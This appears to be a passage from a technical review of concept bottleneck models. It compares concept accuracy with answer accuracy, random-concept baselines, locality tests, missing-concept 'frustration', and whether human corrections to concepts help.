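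In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2026; preprint 2025), Debole, Barbiero and colleagues examined the same problem on more familiar data. They compared an ordinary bottleneck, trained on expert labels, with four models that get their concepts from vision-language models. All five used the experts' list of concepts, so the researchers could check each unit against expert labels. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in 3dshapes (42 concepts), predict the annotated gender of a celebrity in a photograph (39 concepts), and identify bird species (112 concepts).

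The table gives the F1 score for the answers and the average AUC for the concepts. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, answered a yes-or-no question about each concept.

| Model and source of its concepts | 3dshapes: answers | 3dshapes: concepts | Faces: answers | Faces: concepts | Birds: answers | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
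| Simple bottleneck, LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

On all three tasks, the label-free CBM's answers scored nearly as well as the ordinary bottleneck's or better, but its concept scores were far lower. On faces, every model scored at least 0.95 for its answers, while concept scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.75. A user could not have told from the answer scores which models had units that matched their concept names.

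The lowest concept scores are puzzling because they are below 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. Reversing every value would turn an AUC of 0.25 into 0.75. Scores this low may partly reflect how the study calculated them, so the gap between models is better evidence than the absolute values.

Models learned better concepts when their labels were better. On birds, Grounding DINO's labels had 97% precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and 90% recall (the share of true concepts it found), and the model trained on them learned the best concepts of the four models. On 3dshapes, no labeller had a precision above 32%. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images were too unlike the labellers' training data. The labellers date from 2021 to 2024, and newer models may do much better on simple shapes and colours.

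Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with DCI disentanglement and −0.76 with oracle impurity, so more accurate concepts tended to be purer. These results qualify the claim in the study's abstract that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. Checking concept accuracy on a modest labelled sample should therefore reveal much of what the more complicated scores would.

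Fixing the list of concepts removed another source of bad names. In the original versions of these models, a language model writes the lists, and those for bird photographs include "a loud, harsh cry" and "song is a trill". A unit with such a name may help identify the species, but it cannot detect a sound in a photograph.

Debole and colleagues recommend accounting for the labeller's confidence during training and having people annotate the concepts it labels worst. They also expect better vision-language models to help, though these would require more computation.

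### Random words and random directions as a baseline

A concept layer that carries meaning should be more accurate than one with meaningless names. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts for ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and with terms from Roman law. Bottlenecks with a linear concept layer and a linear head still exceeded 85% accuracy.

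The equal-accuracy argument from the theory of task heads applies here too. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single matrix, and with enough concepts, training can reach nearly any matrix the task requires, regardless of what the units between the layers are named.

The random baseline is strong even with fewer concepts than the image vector has dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues give a reason. Suppose a network's activations have d dimensions but vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz for a list z of m numbers. With K random concept directions in the matrix P, the concept values are c = PUz. If K is at least m, a head can almost surely recover z exactly:

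$$z = (PU)^{+} c$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes the mixing. So 60 random directions are enough for a 512-dimensional vector that varies in only 60 directions. On CIFAR-100 and the other datasets they tested, published concept models were only slightly more accurate than the same number of random directions. Since random directions do much worse under a sparse head, as Srivastava and colleagues found, a fair baseline should have the same number of concepts and an equally sparse head.

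Tapli and colleagues' remedy is a two-layer concept predictor with a nonlinear step between the layers, so the model no longer reduces to a single matrix. With this predictor, switching from relevant to random concepts on ImageNet100 lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to about 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The nonlinear step makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but it does not make each unit detect the concept it is named after. Each unit learns to reproduce a vision-language model's score for a phrase, including any mistakes.

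They also propose a check to run before training. For each image, the check turns the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computes their entropy. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 scores are equal.

| Concepts | ImageNet100 | Birds | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the images | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
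| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The relevant concepts score best in every column, but the experts' bird attributes score only slightly higher than the Roman law concepts. One reason may be that many attributes apply to the same bird, which lowers the score. The check can detect a very poor list of concepts, but it gives little evidence of whether a particular unit tracks "striped".

The nonlinear step lowers accuracy, so Tapli and colleagues also train the head to imitate an unrestricted linear classifier. This raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, while the unrestricted classifier reached 91.3%. They caution that imitation might bring label information into the concept layer and leave that question to future work.

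### Where in the image a concept's value comes from

A unit can give the right value for "black beak" while responding to some other part of the bird. It will then fail on a new species with a different combination of features. *Locality* means that a concept's value depends only on the region that determines it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* proposes three tests of this property:

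- Change the image outside the region in whatever way moves the concept's value furthest.
- Compare real images that share the concept's true value, and record the largest difference between their predicted values.
- Cover the region that belongs to a different concept, and measure how much the value changes.

Many models failed, including some whose training data gave them no reason to learn a shortcut, but a failure means something different in each test. Deliberately chosen changes can mislead most image networks, so the test that searches for the worst change is very strict. The comparison of real images does not keep the concept's own region fixed, so two beaks that look different can also produce a difference in the result. The test that covers an unrelated region comes closest to showing what a model's owner needs to know.

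Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, tested whether concepts respond to the correct part of an image in concept bottleneck models (CBMs) that get their concepts without hand labelling. They marked the parts of birds, other animals and cars by hand, then used heatmaps to find the image area that most affected each concept. On bird photographs, this area included the correct part for 65% of concepts in the label-free CBM and 54% in VLG-CBM. On cars, the figures were 38% and 21%.

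They also blacked out the part itself. On birds, the concept's score stayed at 87% of its original value on average in the label-free CBM and 90% in VLG-CBM, so the score for "black beak" hardly depended on whether the beak was visible. A black patch is an unnatural change and might itself look like a black beak, but the heatmaps point to the same problem.

GPT-4o nevertheless classified 68% of VLG-CBM's most influential concepts as present in the bird photographs, compared with 45% of the label-free CBM's. A model can predict concepts that are present by identifying the species and outputting its usual features. This gives correct concept values for familiar species, but for a new species it may give the features of its closest relative.

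Jeon and colleagues' remedy divides the image into patches and uses CLIP to find the patches that match each phrase. The model learns a typical patch for each concept, and training penalises it when other patches influence the concept's value. With this method, the heatmap included the correct part for 72% of concepts on both birds and cars, and classification accuracy was close to that of the other models. But when the researchers blacked out the correct part in bird images, 79% of the score remained. The method therefore makes the units more local, but they still don't depend mainly on the right region.

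### A missing concept that distorts the listed ones

Even a unit that looks in the right place can be hard to interpret if the list of concepts omits one that affects several others. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from sarcasm detection in news headlines. Headlines with more positive sentiment tend to have less negative sentiment, but the intensity of the sentiment rises with both. A person who knows only the two kinds of sentiment can't explain why the model sometimes treats them as similar.

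To detect such conflicts, the researchers compare the directions of the listed concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder that nobody has labelled. A pair of listed concepts r and l is frustrated by an unlabelled feature j if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj} S_{lj})$$

where Z is the similarity between the two listed concepts and S the similarity between a listed concept and the feature. In the sarcasm example, Z is negative, while both values of S are positive. The similarities give more weight to directions that change the answer for borderline cases. Ordinary angles between directions did not reveal the conflict in their experiments.

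A formula in the same study shows how a missing concept changes the meaning of a head's weights. For a yes-or-no task with Gaussian concepts, the best accuracy available from the listed concepts is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance the listed concepts can explain}}{\text{variance they cannot explain}}}$$

In a simple example without noise, one listed concept and one missing concept each have variance 1 and an equal effect on the answer. If the two are uncorrelated, the listed concept allows 75% accuracy and its best weight is 1. If their correlation is 0.5, accuracy rises to 83% and the weight to 1.5. If it is −0.5, accuracy falls to 67% and the weight to 0.5. Someone who reads the weight as the concept's importance would reach three different conclusions, although the concept's own effect is the same in all three cases. A new dataset can change this correlation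 without changing either concept.

In 600 simulations, conflicts of this kind lowered the bottleneck's accuracy and made its concept values less accurate, while an unrestricted network did about equally well whether the missing concept conflicted with the listed ones or reinforced them. The evidence from real data is more limited. For detecting sarcasm and for telling gulls from terns in photographs, the researchers trained one bottleneck with two concepts and another with the missing third concept added. The original two concepts conflicted less in the larger model (p = 0.0488 on both tasks), but each comparison used only ten overlapping splits of the data.

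Parisini and colleagues propose the same remedy, adding the missing concept. The unlabelled feature with the strongest conflict suggests where to look, but a person still has to recognise what it represents and annotate it. The similarities depend on the task, so anyone who trains a new head would have to repeat the search.

### What people can do with the variables

Scores computed from labels are a substitute for asking people to use a model. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross and colleagues (2021) designed a test that requires no names or concept labels. A participant sees a target image and adjusts the model's latents until the decoded image is close enough to the target or time runs out. This should be easy if each latent changes one thing in a predictable way. The scrambled size latent described earlier would make the object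 jump between sizes, so people would struggle with it even though its MIG score is perfect.

The researchers used two synthetic datasets, dSprites and Sinelines, and the MNIST handwritten digits. According to *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024), the researchers recorded how often and how quickly participants succeeded, how far they moved the controls, how difficult they found the task and how large the remaining error was. The test distinguished entangled from disentangled models more reliably than the alternatives the researchers tried. Better performance also correlated with better subjective understanding. Methods known to improve disentanglement on synthetic data made models easier to use on real data too.

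This is direct evidence that disentanglement helps people control a model. But the participants controlled the image a decoder produced, not a task head's answer. Researchers also applied the methods separately to each dataset, so the result does not show that a latent keeps its meaning across datasets.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined explanations that relate a trained model's outputs to named concepts labelled in a separate "probe" dataset. Different probe datasets led to very different explanations of the same model. One possible reason is that a unit's meaning can depend on the images used to define it, as with the striped patterns in Elements. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a network recognises kitchens more reliably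 than toasters, it probably doesn't rely on toasters to recognise kitchens. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

In their studies with people, the useful number of concepts was 32 or fewer. Most of the reusable vocabularies described earlier are far larger, and even AnyBottle's smallest selection had 34 concepts. Sparse heads reduce the number a person sees for one answer, but someone who moves between tasks has to learn many more in total.

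Neither study appears to have tested whether people can apply what they learn about a model on one task to a second task. An experimenter could have one group learn the model's variables on a first task, then replace the model's head and ask the group to predict and correct its answers on a second task. If the variables keep their meaning in a way people can use, this group should do better than people who first see the model on the second task.

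### Whether imperfect names are good enough for corrections

A defender of reused concepts could reply that a name need not be exact, as long as it helps a person improve the model. Two experiments described earlier support this. Participants in a study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved models by deleting concepts they chose by name, and Rao and colleagues did the same on Waterbirds.

These edits can work even when a unit's name is imprecise. Suppose the "dog" unit also responds to rugs. Removing it from the class "table" still helps if neither dogs nor rugs are a good reason to answer "table". The person making the edit also does not need to know what value the unit should have on any image.

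Correcting a value on a single image requires more, because the head has to respond properly to the value a person enters. The head trained on the layer that learned from abstract patterns must have adapted to that layer's faults, so true values could give it combinations absent from its training. Schmalwasser and colleagues did not test such corrections, but in the bird models of Koh and colleagues and of Verghese and colleagues, true values sometimes failed to improve the answers or, partway through a series of corrections, made them worse.

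A successful correction also doesn't prove that the concept's name was right. Debole and colleagues note that leakage has made some models respond better to corrections, and the leaked information may be useless for a new task.

The reply is therefore convincing for removing a suspect concept from a head, provided someone checks the result on labelled images from the new task. It is much weaker for overwriting values one image at a time. Before doing that, an owner can correct a concept on a small labelled sample, then repeat the test with that concept's values shuffled between images. If the shuffled values help as much as the true ones, the improvement does not come from the concept.
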